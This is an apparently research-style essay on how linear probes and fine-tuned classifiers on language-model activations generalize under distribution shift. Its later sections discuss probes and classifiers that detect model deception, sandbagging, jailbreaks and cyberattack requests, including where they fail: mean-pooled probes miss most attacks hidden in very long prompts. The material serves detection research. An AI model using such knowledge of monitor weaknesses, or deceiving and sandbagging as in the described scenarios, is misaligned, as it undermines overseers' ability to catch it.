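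Retraining a linear probe on randomly rotated activations doesn't change its accuracy, so random rotation is not a useful baseline for that accuracy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists random orthogonal transformations, which include rotations, among its possible baselines. They suit claims about individual neurons because they mix the neurons together. But a rotation preserves the dot product of any two activation vectors. Gradient descent from zero produces weights that are a linear combination of the training activations, so rotating the activations rotates the weights in the same way, and every example gets the same score as before.

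### Networks that have learned nothing

Hewitt and Liang used linear probes to tag parts of speech from ELMo's representations. A probe on the trained network's second layer was 96.6% accurate, and a probe on a version whose context-mixing layers had random weights was 96.3% accurate. Training those layers therefore added only 0.3 percentage points. Comparing the trained network only with guessing would have made its training seem much more important.

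The two layers differed more in selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. Selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one, so the probe learned 65.2% of the random tags from the trained layer and 75.7% from the untrained one. Individual words were easier to recognize from the untrained layer, and recognizing words is enough to get most tags right.

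*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. As an equivalent check for language models, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on networks with random weights as well as on the trained one.

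If B is the number of randomized networks, the test computes

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well as the trained one)/(B + 1)

With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks:

| Task | Model and probe | What was randomized | Result |
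|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDb) | BERT-base, linear probe on 1,000 sentences | The whole model | No layer significantly better than the randomized networks |
| Parts of speech | BERT-base, logistic regression on 500 sentences | The whole model | Only middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M, ridge regression | All layers above the word embeddings | Last layers better by about 25 standard deviations |

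On the film reviews, every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, so a conventional analysis would have concluded that BERT represents sentiment. At a threshold of 0.05, the negative result means that for each layer, at least five of the 100 randomized networks did as well as the trained one. Training may still add something, because the trained model's lead over the randomized networks grew in later layers and might have been significant with a larger sample.

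An untrained network can classify reviews because its input still identifies the words. BERT gives each of about 30,000 tokens a list of 768 numbers, and in a randomized copy these lists are arbitrary but still differ from one another. Averaging them over a sentence gives a random projection of the sentence's word counts. The random layers above only partly scramble this information, so a probe can still learn that "wonderful" counts for a good review and "dull" against it.

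The study of place names shows that a random baseline depends on which weights researchers randomize. It randomized the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone predicted coordinates with an R² of about 0.45, meaning that the predictions accounted for about 45% of the variation. When the embeddings passed through randomized layers, R² fell to about 0.38. Trained layers did only slightly better than randomized ones. The gap at the end of the network was still 25 standard deviations, because the 100 randomized networks gave nearly identical results.

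Much of the geographic information the model had learned was therefore already in the embeddings. A network with trained embeddings and random layers still contains learned features, so a probe's success on it can't show that the probe would succeed without them.

### The same comparison on the target

The experiments on untrained networks by Hewitt and Liang and in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* all test probes on the same kind of data they were trained on, so they don't measure transfer. To measure it, researchers would have to train one probe on a trained network and one on an untrained network, choose a task where both do about equally well on the source data, and test both on the target data.

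Suppose a probe on the trained network and a probe on an untrained one have the same number of weights and fit the source equally well. If they also did equally well on the target, a constrained classifier reading arbitrary features would be enough to explain the transfer. If the probe on the untrained network did worse on the target, learned features would have to be responsible for the difference.

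Suppose a probe is trained on film reviews and tested on restaurant reviews. A probe on an untrained network can learn that "overlong" is bad. But "overcooked" never appears in the film reviews, and the untrained network gives it an arbitrary vector, so the probe's response to it is arbitrary. A trained model may represent both words as complaints, in which case a probe that learns from "overlong" can also classify "overcooked". Both probes could be equally accurate on new film reviews.

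Some published results are hard to explain without learned features. For example, Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on comparisons between numbers also work on statements about Spanish words. The few words that the two datasets share are little help in telling which statements are true, so a probe on a fully randomized network should score close to chance on the Spanish statements, however well it fitted the numbers. This prediction is based on how randomized networks work rather than on a measurement, but it implies a very large gap between trained and randomized networks.

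Tsatsos measured how much a model's features add to a classifier that sees only the words of a prompt. This comparison can substitute for an untrained-network baseline, because an untrained network provides little beyond word counts. The features added a lot on prompts that were alarming but innocent, but for some models they added very little on his other set. The contribution of learned features evidently depends on the distribution shift, so a single random baseline can't establish it for every shift.

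Probes with the same number of weights can still differ in capacity. Hewitt and Liang's probe memorized more random tags on the untrained layer, while Li and colleagues found that probes memorized fewer after all of GPT-2's weights were reset. A probe on an untrained network might do worse on the target because the network's features make memorizing easier, rather than because they lack the concept. Researchers can check this by running a control task on both networks and adjusting the penalties until the probes memorize equally well.

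Even if the trained network clearly outperformed a random one, that would suggest only that the model learned something useful for the target. It wouldn't show that this information lies along one direction. The distortion explanation also relies on good pretrained features, so it would fit the same result.

Fine-tuning both the trained and the untrained network as well would separate the explanations further. An untrained network has no concept direction to find and no learned features for fine-tuning to damage. If the probe still beat the fine-tuned classifier on the target there, capacity or implicit regularization would be the likely reason. If the probe led only on trained networks, limited capacity might still contribute, but only by making the probe rely on features the model had learned.

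## Shrinking fine-tuning: low rank, few layers and early stopping

If probes generalize better because they can fit less, limiting how much a fine-tuned classifier can fit should also improve its generalization. Researchers can test this by gradually lowering the rank of LoRA's corrections, training fewer layers or stopping training sooner, and measuring source and target accuracy at each step. When the rank or the number of trained layers reaches zero, only the linear output head still learns, so the fine-tuned classifier is a probe.

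However, mass mean shift may have beaten fine-tuning for reasons other than being a probe. In GENIES, the LoRA classifier's output head read the final layer, while mass mean shift compared averages from 48 attention heads. Removing LoRA would have left a logistic probe on the final layer, which might have done worse than mass mean shift. A fair test needs a probe that reads the same layer as the fine-tuned classifier and uses the same loss.

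If the capacity explanation is right, tightening the restriction should lower source accuracy and raise target accuracy until it matches the probe's. The distortion explanation allows for the same result, because a tighter restriction usually changes the model's features less. Low-rank LoRA matching the probe would therefore fit both explanations. Researchers could separate them by varying the rank and the size of the change independently, for example by comparing a rank-1 correction that moves the activations a long way to a rank-64 correction with a penalty that keeps them close to their original values. The capacity explanation predicts that the rank-1 correction would transfer better, and the distortion explanation predicts that the rank-64 one would.

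Other results would count more directly against the capacity explanation. If target accuracy stayed low at every rank and jumped only with the model frozen, the harm would come from changing the features at all, or from training several layers together, which lets a cue's early lead compound. If target accuracy fell as the restriction tightened, fine-tuning would have learned something useful for the target that a probe couldn't use. The concept-direction explanation makes no clear prediction about rank, because it doesn't specify what fine-tuning does to the direction.

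### Counting weights

Suppose a model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096, and four square matrices per layer that LoRA can correct. A rank-r correction to one matrix has 2 × 4,096 × r weights.

| What training can change | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | 4,097 |
| Linear probe on all 32 layers | 131,073 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one matrix | 8,192 |
| LoRA, rank 1, four matrices in every layer | 1,048,576 |
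| LoRA, rank 64, four matrices in every layer | 67,108,864 |
| The same matrices in full | 2,147,483,648 |

The LoRA counts exclude the output head, which adds 4,097 weights. Lowering the rank from 64 to 1 in every layer cuts the number of weights by a factor of 64, but still leaves about 256 times as many as the probe has. Lowering the rank alone therefore can't make LoRA nearly as small as the probe.

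Weight counts are also a poor guide to capacity, because the same correction can do much more in one place than in another. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the corrected layer computes

Wx + b(a · x)

The number a · x is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, like a probe's score. The layer then multiplies b by this number and adds the result to its output.

Suppose the output head, with weights w, reads this output directly. The score is

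w · (Wx + b(a · x)) = (Wᵀw + (w · b)a) · x

This is still a single weighted sum of x. The correction has twice as many weights as a linear probe on x, but it can fit only labellings that the probe can also fit.

Now put the same correction in an early layer, and return to the cue fq, the product of a response's tone and the type of instruction, which a linear probe can't use if the activation contains only f and q. Suppose that a later, frozen layer computes |z| for some number z that is normally zero. A rank-1 correction can read f + q and add it to z. The later layer then outputs 2 when f and q agree and 0 when they differ, so

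|f + q| − 1 = fq

The output head can now classify every source example correctly. The correction only added two numbers, and the frozen layer supplied the nonlinear step. In a real model, the correction would also apply at every token, and attention could carry its effects to the token the output head reads.

A sweep over rank can also change how far each training step moves the model. LoRA implementations usually multiply BA by α/r, where α is a constant the developer chooses. With α = 32, the multiplier is 2 at rank 16 but 32 at rank 1. If researchers leave α and the learning rate unchanged, a lower rank may not mean a smaller change to the features. They should measure the change in activations as well as report the rank.

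### Comparing probes with fine-tuned classifiers

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* makes a clean comparison between a probe and a fine-tuned classifier, because both use the same head. The head reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The fine-tuned version adds LoRA to all the layers before it, along with a loss term, with a default weight of 0.01, that limits changes to the underlying language model. On Llama-3.3-70B, adding LoRA raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.90. This is a clear improvement, but it was measured on the kind of long-form text that the detectors were trained on, where extra freedom to fit the data could help under every explanation.

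Maiya and colleagues found the opposite on familiar data. They compared supervised probes with full fine-tuning and with rank-64 LoRA applied to every module, using Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Each method trained on 5,000 examples, and fine-tuning made one pass through them. The probes did better at every model size, both at judging text quality and at common-sense reasoning.

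The test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so fine-tuning did worse on the source itself, and the result is not evidence about transfer. In GENIES, by contrast, LoRA learned tasks better than the probe when trained on them directly. On text quality, the fine-tuned models in the Gemma comparison did worse than even unsupervised probes, so they had probably learned too little rather than too much. Maiya and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning needs many more labels for subjective judgements, and they expect it to overtake probes when labels are plentiful.

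Another difference is that the fine-tuned models generated a choice, while the probes compared activations for both possible choices. Maiya and colleagues tested probes and prompting, but not fine-tuned models, on deliberately misleading pairs of responses. The probes lost less accuracy than prompting did on all but one set.

Cunningham and colleagues came closer to testing the capacity explanation, because they varied how many layers of their jailbreak detector they retrained. Their training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 that disguised dangerous questions, using some methods absent from the training data, and another 2,500 that human testers had written to attack other classifiers. The detector therefore faced a real distribution shift, though a milder one than from Python problems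 to US history.

They retrained the last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers and averaged the results over three orderings of the training data. Retraining one layer beat all the linear probes. Retraining more layers made no clear difference, and all the partly retrained models did slightly worse than a fully retrained one. If capacity were what harmed transfer, the probes should have done best and the fully retrained model worst.

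Two features of the design weaken this as evidence against the capacity explanation. The training set was over 100 times as large as those in GENIES, so a flexible method was less likely to overfit. More training data also favoured fine-tuning in the reward models of Yang and colleagues. In addition, Cunningham and colleagues made the learning rate inversely proportional to the number of layers they trained, so the versions with more trainable layers were updated in smaller steps, which could have protected their features.

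The detectors' results on source data point towards the features explanation rather than the capacity one. Partly retrained detectors handled unfamiliar test prompts as well as fully trained smaller models did, despite a much higher loss on held-out source data. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the larger model the detectors are built on. The fully retrained version of that model did slightly better on the test than the partly retrained detectors, so its extra freedom did no visible harm, although the capacity explanation implies that fitting the source less closely should help.

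In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a later paper on jailbreaks, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a linear probe trained on all the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with two fine-tuned classifiers, one built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third of Haiku's size. The test set had about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose attempts were never used for training. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the smallest classifier and almost as many as the Haiku one, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

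This comparison doesn't isolate capacity, because the probe used a larger model than either fine-tuned classifier did. Comparing versions of the probe is more informative. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read every layer, and more succeeded when it read fewer layers. In the 32-layer model above, a probe that read every layer would have 32 times as many weights as a probe that read one. Here the larger probe did better on attacks by people whose work was absent from the training data, presumably because the extra layers supplied useful features.

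An older study found good transfer with both probes and fine-tuning. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained Llama-2-70B on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. In one set of school science questions, the easy ones were for grades 3 to 5 and the hard ones were for grade 8. They used linear probes, prompts with up to ten examples, and QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model stored at reduced precision. The QLoRA corrections had rank 16. Their main measure was

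supervision gap recovered = (Easy − Unsupervised)/(Hard − Unsupervised)

All three quantities are accuracies on hard questions. The first is measured after training on easy questions, the second after training on hard questions, and the third without training. If they were 68%, 70% and 60%, for example, training on easy questions would have recovered 80% of the gap between no training and training on hard questions.

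Hase and colleagues usually found values between 70% and 100%, which they describe as robust across training methods. They suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, regardless of difficulty. Evidently, a classifier could transfer well here without frozen features or a probe's low capacity. This agrees with the result on the extreme shifts in GENIES, where LoRA and mass mean shift tied. A cue that worked on easy questions need not point to the wrong answer on harder ones, so overfitting to source-specific cues may do little damage.

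Low capacity isn't enough for transfer either. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that linear probes often matched or beat more complex hallucination detectors on data from their training distribution. Outside it, both the linear probes and the leading detectors performed close to chance. Shrinking a fine-tuned classifier until it resembled one of these probes would not have helped on the new data.

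### Lowering the rank

Among experiments that vary the rank, *MS-MFAD* (2026) gives the clearest support for the capacity explanation. It fine-tuned a multimodal language model with LoRA to detect fake faces in images, and measured the share of fakes that the model accepted as real. This error stayed low at every rank on datasets from the training domain, but on an unfamiliar dataset it varied a lot and was relatively low at rank 8. The paper concludes that limiting capacity can keep a model from overfitting to its source domain.

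But the error was high even at rank 8, and it didn't rise steadily with rank. It fell again at one of the larger ranks, which the paper says might reflect either more robust features or overfitting that had leveled off. This error rate also doesn't count real faces that the model rejects, so a model that rejected more faces of every kind would seem to improve. The sweep used only one unfamiliar dataset, so its results are suggestive at most.

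In Le and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments on language, halving the rank also improved transfer but slightly reduced performance on the source. This fits the capacity explanation, but penalties on change improved transfer more.

Rank also affects sample overfitting. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) applied LoRA to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The gap between training and test performance generally grew with rank, though more slowly than the paper's worst-case bound, which grows with the square root of the rank. These results support the premise that a higher rank lets LoRA fit more of the chance patterns in its training data, but they don't show that a higher rank makes it rely more on cues that hold throughout the source.

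Testing a fine-tuned model on tasks it could already do helps show how rank affects the original features. *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports such a test for CLIP. The researchers fine-tuned the model on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, then measured its accuracy on nine other image datasets without training it on any of them.

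| Version of CLIP | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 80.0% | 64.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 81.3% | 62.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.5% | 52.8% |

Rank-4 LoRA achieved 82% of full fine-tuning's gain on ImageNet with 14% of its loss on the other datasets. Raising the rank from 4 to 32 increased the ImageNet score by 1.3 points and reduced the score on the other datasets by 2.5 points.

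Most of the nine datasets involve different tasks, not the ImageNet task on new data, so the accuracy losses measure forgetting rather than a trade-off between source and target. A newly trained head might recover some of the accuracy, so the losses don't prove that the features have lost information. Still, the results show that a lower rank can preserve more of a model's earlier abilities, so better transfer at a low rank would fit the distortion explanation as well as the capacity one.

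Fine-tuning that changes relatively few weights can still have a large effect on how well a probe works. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) trained linear probes to detect hallucinations before and after parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a group of methods that includes LoRA. After fine-tuning, the probes did better on TriviaQA but worse on NQ-Open, both of which are question-answering datasets. Changes in the features may not be the only cause, because a fine-tuned model also gives different answers, so the probe has different hallucinations to detect.

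*A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) describes a procedure that would suit a more careful test of rank. Its experiments first train a linear probe on the frozen model, then fix the probe and apply LoRA to a single matrix, at ranks from 1 to 512. Every run starts from the same probe, so any later change in accuracy must come from the LoRA update. One set of experiments uses MPNet-base, a language model with a width of 768, and another uses an image model.

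Researchers could use this procedure to plot source and target accuracy against rank. However, it trains the head first, which reduces distortion according to the theory of Kumar and colleagues. It may therefore understate the harm from ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a random head and the features together. The largest ranks are another reason to distrust weight counts. At rank 512, the correction has 786,432 weights, a third more than the full 768 by 768 matrix, yet it can't produce every possible change to that matrix.

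### Stopping sooner

During fine-tuning, a model passes through many classifiers. Researchers can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every few steps and measure its source and target accuracy. Plotting target accuracy against source accuracy gives a curve for fine-tuning and a single point for the probe. If the capacity explanation is right, target accuracy should first rise with source accuracy and then fall as the model learns cues specific to the source.

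The most useful comparison is between the probe and a fine-tuning checkpoint with the same source accuracy. If they also have the same target accuracy, the probe's advantage could come from fitting the source less closely, but if the probe is still ahead on the target, there must be another reason. An early checkpoint differs from a small classifier, though, because its head has had little training and all of its trainable weights have already started to move. The comparison of early stopping with ridge regression doesn't cover a deep network whose features are changing.

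Whether stopping early helps depends on which cue the model learns first. In the earlier example combining tone and instruction type, a network might first learn to use i, the instruction-following feature, and only later learn to compute fq. Its source accuracy would then rise from 90% to 100%, while its target accuracy would fall from 90% to 50%. Stopping between the two stages would give the network the same target accuracy as the probe.

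Response length behaves differently because the model can use it from the start. In the earlier toy model of a strong cue and a weaker concept, the classifier's weights keep the same proportions throughout training. If length is the stronger feature, every checkpoint ranks the target responses backwards, so early stopping can't help.

Researchers also have to choose a checkpoint, and they usually take the one with the lowest loss on held-out source examples. In the tone example, this rule selects a late checkpoint, because the product fq predicts every source label. Testing on held-out source data can detect overfitting to the sample, but not reliance on a cue that will fail elsewhere. The jailbreak detectors with retrained final layers are an example. Cunningham and colleagues found that loss on source data was a poor guide to test performance across different kinds of detector.

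In the tone example, researchers who chose a checkpoint by target accuracy would pick the early one and report 90%. But they would then be using the target labels to learn which cue to trust, which they couldn't learn from the source data. Even a few target labels can be very informative, as the sycophancy test in GENIES showed. A developer with target labels could instead use them to train the classifier or to choose the probe's layer and penalty.

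A smaller, statistical problem is that the best of several equally good checkpoints will tend to look better than it is. With 250 test examples and a true accuracy of 60%, chance alone gives each measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 3 points. Using separate target examples to choose the checkpoint and to report its accuracy removes this bias, but the choice still uses target labels.

LoRA's deficit in GENIES appeared despite a coarse form of early stopping. Clymer and colleagues used the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss, but they saved one only every 25 steps, and they don't specify whether the evaluation examples came from the source. With 32 examples in each step and about 650 in the training set, one pass took about 20 steps, so the model had seen the whole training set at least once by the first checkpoint. Target accuracy could have briefly peaked and fallen before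 then.

Clymer and colleagues plot checkpoints for the shift from short to long preferred responses, with target examples making up 5% of the training data, or about 32 examples in which the longer response is better. They suspect the model memorized these exceptions while still relying on length. If so, stopping sooner would mainly have prevented the memorization and left the preference for short responses in place. Their evaluation loss would also have been a poor guide to when to stop if it came from source data, where the shorter response is always better.

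Early stopping has a somewhat different role in weak-to-strong generalization (Burns et al., 2023), where a stronger model is trained on a weaker model's labels, because those labels include the weaker model's systematic mistakes. The stronger model might learn the concept first and the mistakes later, in which case its accuracy against the correct labels would peak partway through training.

In Le and colleagues' later experiments, early stopping improved results on the source and on both targets. The capacity explanation's distinctive prediction is that a restriction will improve results on the target but make them somewhat worse on the source. A gain on both could instead mean that early stopping reduced overfitting to the sample or kept the stronger model from copying some of the weaker one's mistakes.

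Choosing a checkpoint by target accuracy isn't a fair measure of generalization, but it gives an upper limit on what early stopping could achieve. If even the best checkpoint does worse than the probe, as happened with the image classifiers of Kumar and colleagues, training for too long can't fully explain the probe's lead.

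## Holding capacity fixed: does it matter which directions the probe may use?

Changing a classifier's rank, number of trained layers or stopping time affects both how much it can fit and how far the model's features move. Researchers can separate these effects by freezing the model, fixing the probe's size and training method, and varying only the directions the probe may read. If capacity explains transfer, probes of equal size should transfer about equally well. They don't in the two-number example, and earlier results from real models suggest the same. Equally large probes transferred differently at different layers of the quirky models, and in GENIES changing the prompt was enough to remove LAT's lead over LoRA.

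### Equally many components, chosen differently

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, made this kind of comparison with probes that detect deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution.) They averaged the layer 15 activations over each response's tokens and trained logistic probes on one source dataset, in which the model plays a role that gives it a chance to lie. After GPT-4o labelled the responses and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, 231 examples remained, of which 172 were deceptive.

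The probes were tested on three targets. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, the model has already hidden its use of inside information and is asked to confirm that it used none. In Sandbagging, the model is told to do badly on purpose at some tasks and behave normally on others.

Yoo and Skapars controlled which directions a probe could use by restricting it to chosen principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the source activations vary along them. For each target, they ran a greedy search for the best subset of the first 100 components. The search started with no components. At each step, it tried adding each remaining component, trained a probe on the source, and kept the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. It stopped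 when no component improved AUROC by more than 0.001. The target labels affected only the choice of components, because the probe's weights were always learned from the source. The final scores are for target examples that the search hadn't used.

On average, the search chose 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging.

| Probe | Insider Trading Report | Insider Trading Confirm | Sandbagging |
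|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on source, full activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on source, 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |
| Trained on source, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| Trained on target, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

(The paper gives no exact figures for the two dashes.) Greedily choosing components using target labels raised AUROC by 0.22 and 0.23 on the two hard targets, nearly to the level of a probe trained on the target itself. The same number of components chosen for high variance did much worse on both. They matched the greedy choice only on Insider Trading Confirm, where the full probe already did well.

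By Cover's count, two probes with 15 components each can fit the same number of labellings of the source data. Capacity in this sense therefore can't explain why one transfers much better than the other.

Large cuts in capacity also seem to have helped little by themselves. A probe on the full activations can fit any labelling of 231 examples. With 100 components it can fit only about 3% of them, and with 19 practically none. Yoo and Skapars plot the result for a source probe with all 100 components, but they don't state its AUROC or claim that the cut helped. They conclude that, within those 100 components, the source probe still learns a direction that doesn't generalize. On Sandbagging, the 19 components chosen from descriptions beat the 19 with the highest variance by a wide margin, yet reached only 0.662. The high-variance probe therefore probably did no better than the full probe, which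 reached 0.606, although it could fit far fewer labellings.

### Why large gaps don't identify the right components

Yoo and Skapars also tried two simpler ways of choosing components, ranking them by their weight in a probe trained on either the source or the target. In both cases, they then trained a new probe on the source using the top components. With the source ranking, the new probe transferred about as well as one trained on the full activations. With the target ranking, it did well on Insider Trading Report, less well than with the greedy choice on Insider Trading Confirm, and worse than chance on Sandbagging.

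It may seem odd that components which separate the target classes well can produce a probe that ranks them backwards. The reason is easiest to see with difference-in-means. Let δⱼ be the gap between the class means along component j in the source, and let δ′ⱼ be the same gap in the target. The probe uses δⱼ as its weight, so the average lead of positive examples over negative ones in the target is

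Σ δⱼδ′ⱼ

A component helps only if its two gaps have the same sign. Suppose there are four:

| Component | Source gap | Target gap | Contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −3 | −12 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With all four components, the lead is 3. The two components with the largest source gaps, A and B, give a lead of −6, and the two with the largest target gaps, C and A, give −4. B and C together give 14. All three pairs have the same capacity, but only a method that compares the source with the target can show that A should be removed.

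This account fits the weaker form of the concept explanation, in which some of a model's features keep their meaning when the data change and others don't. It gives less support to the idea of one shared direction for deception. Five components appear in the greedy choices for more than one target, whereas random choices of the same sizes would share about four. We would expect more overlap if a few components represented deception in every setting, although low overlap doesn't prove that the targets need different features, since several subsets may work equally well.

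### What the comparison leaves open

None of the comparisons, including those in the appendix, uses random subsets of the same size. This matters because the high-variance components are an unusual control. Ten of the 12 components with the highest variance are also among the 15 with the largest weights in the source probe, so this control mostly keeps the features that had already failed to transfer. The greedy choices have average variance ranks of about 53, 61 and 47, close to the 50.5 expected from a random draw. Perhaps much of their advantage came from avoiding the first few components, which a random subset would also mostly avoid. If so, the result would still show that equally small subspaces can transfer differently, but not that the greedy search had found an especially good one.

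A defender of the capacity explanation could also object that probes of equal size can still differ in capacity in practice. All the probes used the same penalty setting, and a fixed penalty restrains low-variance components more than high-variance ones, so the greedy probes may have fitted the source less closely. Yoo and Skapars don't report how well each subset fitted the source, so their experiment doesn't rule this out.

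The greedy result also depends heavily on target labels. For Sandbagging, each search used about 500 labelled target examples, more than twice the number of source examples used to fit the probe's weights. Yoo and Skapars therefore treat the result as an upper limit on transfer rather than a fair estimate.

The study used one model, one layer and one source dataset. It included no causal check, such as removing the chosen components while the model runs, and didn't compare the probes with a fine-tuned classifier. It can help explain why some probes transfer better than others, but the further claim that fine-tuning relies on the wrong components needs separate evidence.

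### Choosing components from their descriptions

The choice that used no target data is closer to what a developer could do. For each of the 100 components, Yoo and Skapars took the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked GPT-5-mini to describe the contrast between the two groups and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception in other settings. They told it to give low scores to surface cues and task-specific wording. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in each of two runs.

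A probe on these 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the full probe and the greedy one on Insider Trading Report, and 25% on Sandbagging. It also beat a probe on the other 81 components on all three targets. The capacity explanation also predicts that 19 components will transfer better than 81, so the comparison with the 19 highest-variance components, which holds the number of components constant, is better evidence that the choice of features mattered.

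The descriptions don't explain the success very clearly. Component 62, which the greedy search chose for both hard targets, contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, and it scored 6. Component 7, which had the largest weight in the source probe, contrasts denying or deflecting with admitting, but it scored only 3 because it seemed to depend on words such as "No". The search also chose component 9 for both hard targets, although the judge thought it mainly separated talk of medical leave from talk of projects. Three of the five components that the search chose more than once had the top score, compared with about one expected by chance. The judge's ratings therefore seem somewhat informative, but five components are too few to show how much.

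### Sparse autoencoders under shift

If interpretable features generalize better, probes built from them should have an advantage when the data change. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers call the weights latents, and many of them respond to a recognizable topic or phrase.

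Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the few sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents whose average activations differed most between the classes. For eight of their 113 tasks, they tested the probes on data that differed in kind from the training data. Two tests were harder versions of standard language tasks, three used translated text, and three altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. On Gemma-2-9B, the SAE probes often generalized worse than logistic regression on the full activations. They also had no consistent advantage when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

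In one especially clear case, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The latent did not activate on the French phrase, and it activated more strongly on the English phrase than on translations into any of 15 languages.

The probe did not transfer, even though a probe on one latent can fit almost nothing and this latent had a sensible description, "mentions of living rooms". This counts against the capacity explanation. It also shows that a direction with a clear meaning in the source need not be one the model uses for the concept everywhere.

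Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing misleading latents. For three tasks, they took the eight latents with the largest class differences and had the language model o1 rank their descriptions by relevance, telling it how the test data would change. Cutting the probe from eight latents to the most relevant one raised AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a question-answering task. These gains were small compared with the drop in AUROC from source to target, so the researchers concluded that spurious latents were not the main problem.

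The description-based gain in the deception study was larger on Insider Trading Report (0.175) and about the same on Sandbagging (0.056). One possible reason is that GPT-5-mini rated all 100 components, while o1 could only discard latents from the eight that the source labels had already picked out. If those eight left out the useful features, narrowing them to fewer or more readable ones would help little.

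### Changing the training data or the pooling

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) kept the probe linear and changed its training data. He trained probes on Gemma 3 models to distinguish answers given under an instruction to lie from those given under an instruction to be honest, then tested them on answers in styles such as Shakespearean English, slang and sarcasm. When he added four other styles to the training data, the average AUROC on the unseen styles rose from 0.916 to 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.921 to 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

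The number of weights didn't change, so a smaller probe can't explain the improvement. Varied data help, as averaging over several prompts does, by making style a weaker predictor of the label. But the better probe may not have found deception. On the original data, Sachin Kumar's probes scored equally well whether the model lied or answered correctly despite the instruction. They apparently detected the instruction, and the added styles may only have made that detection more robust.

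His probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. In the largest model, a probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs, so the direction had the wrong sign there, like component A in the example above. This is evidence against a single direction for all deception, or at least against one that these training sets can identify.

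*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes, all linear, and likewise attributes part of their uneven performance to the composition of their training data. One probe was trained on plain factual statements and could perform poorly on chat-formatted text. Yoo and Skapars also cite Kirch and colleagues (2026), who studied off-policy training data (text the probed model didn't produce), as evidence that probes that do well on their source data can be unreliable on other data. The origin of the training text doesn't change the number of weights in a linear probe, so any effect it has would have to come from the data rather than from the probe's size.

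A failure to transfer can also arise after the probe has scored each token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data included no very long prompts, but they tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
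|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The first two probes learn their weights the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a short attack. If 100 attack tokens score 10 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 4.5 in a prompt of 200 tokens but almost −1 in a prompt of 900,000. Using the highest moving average still detects the attack, but it also raises many more false alarms.

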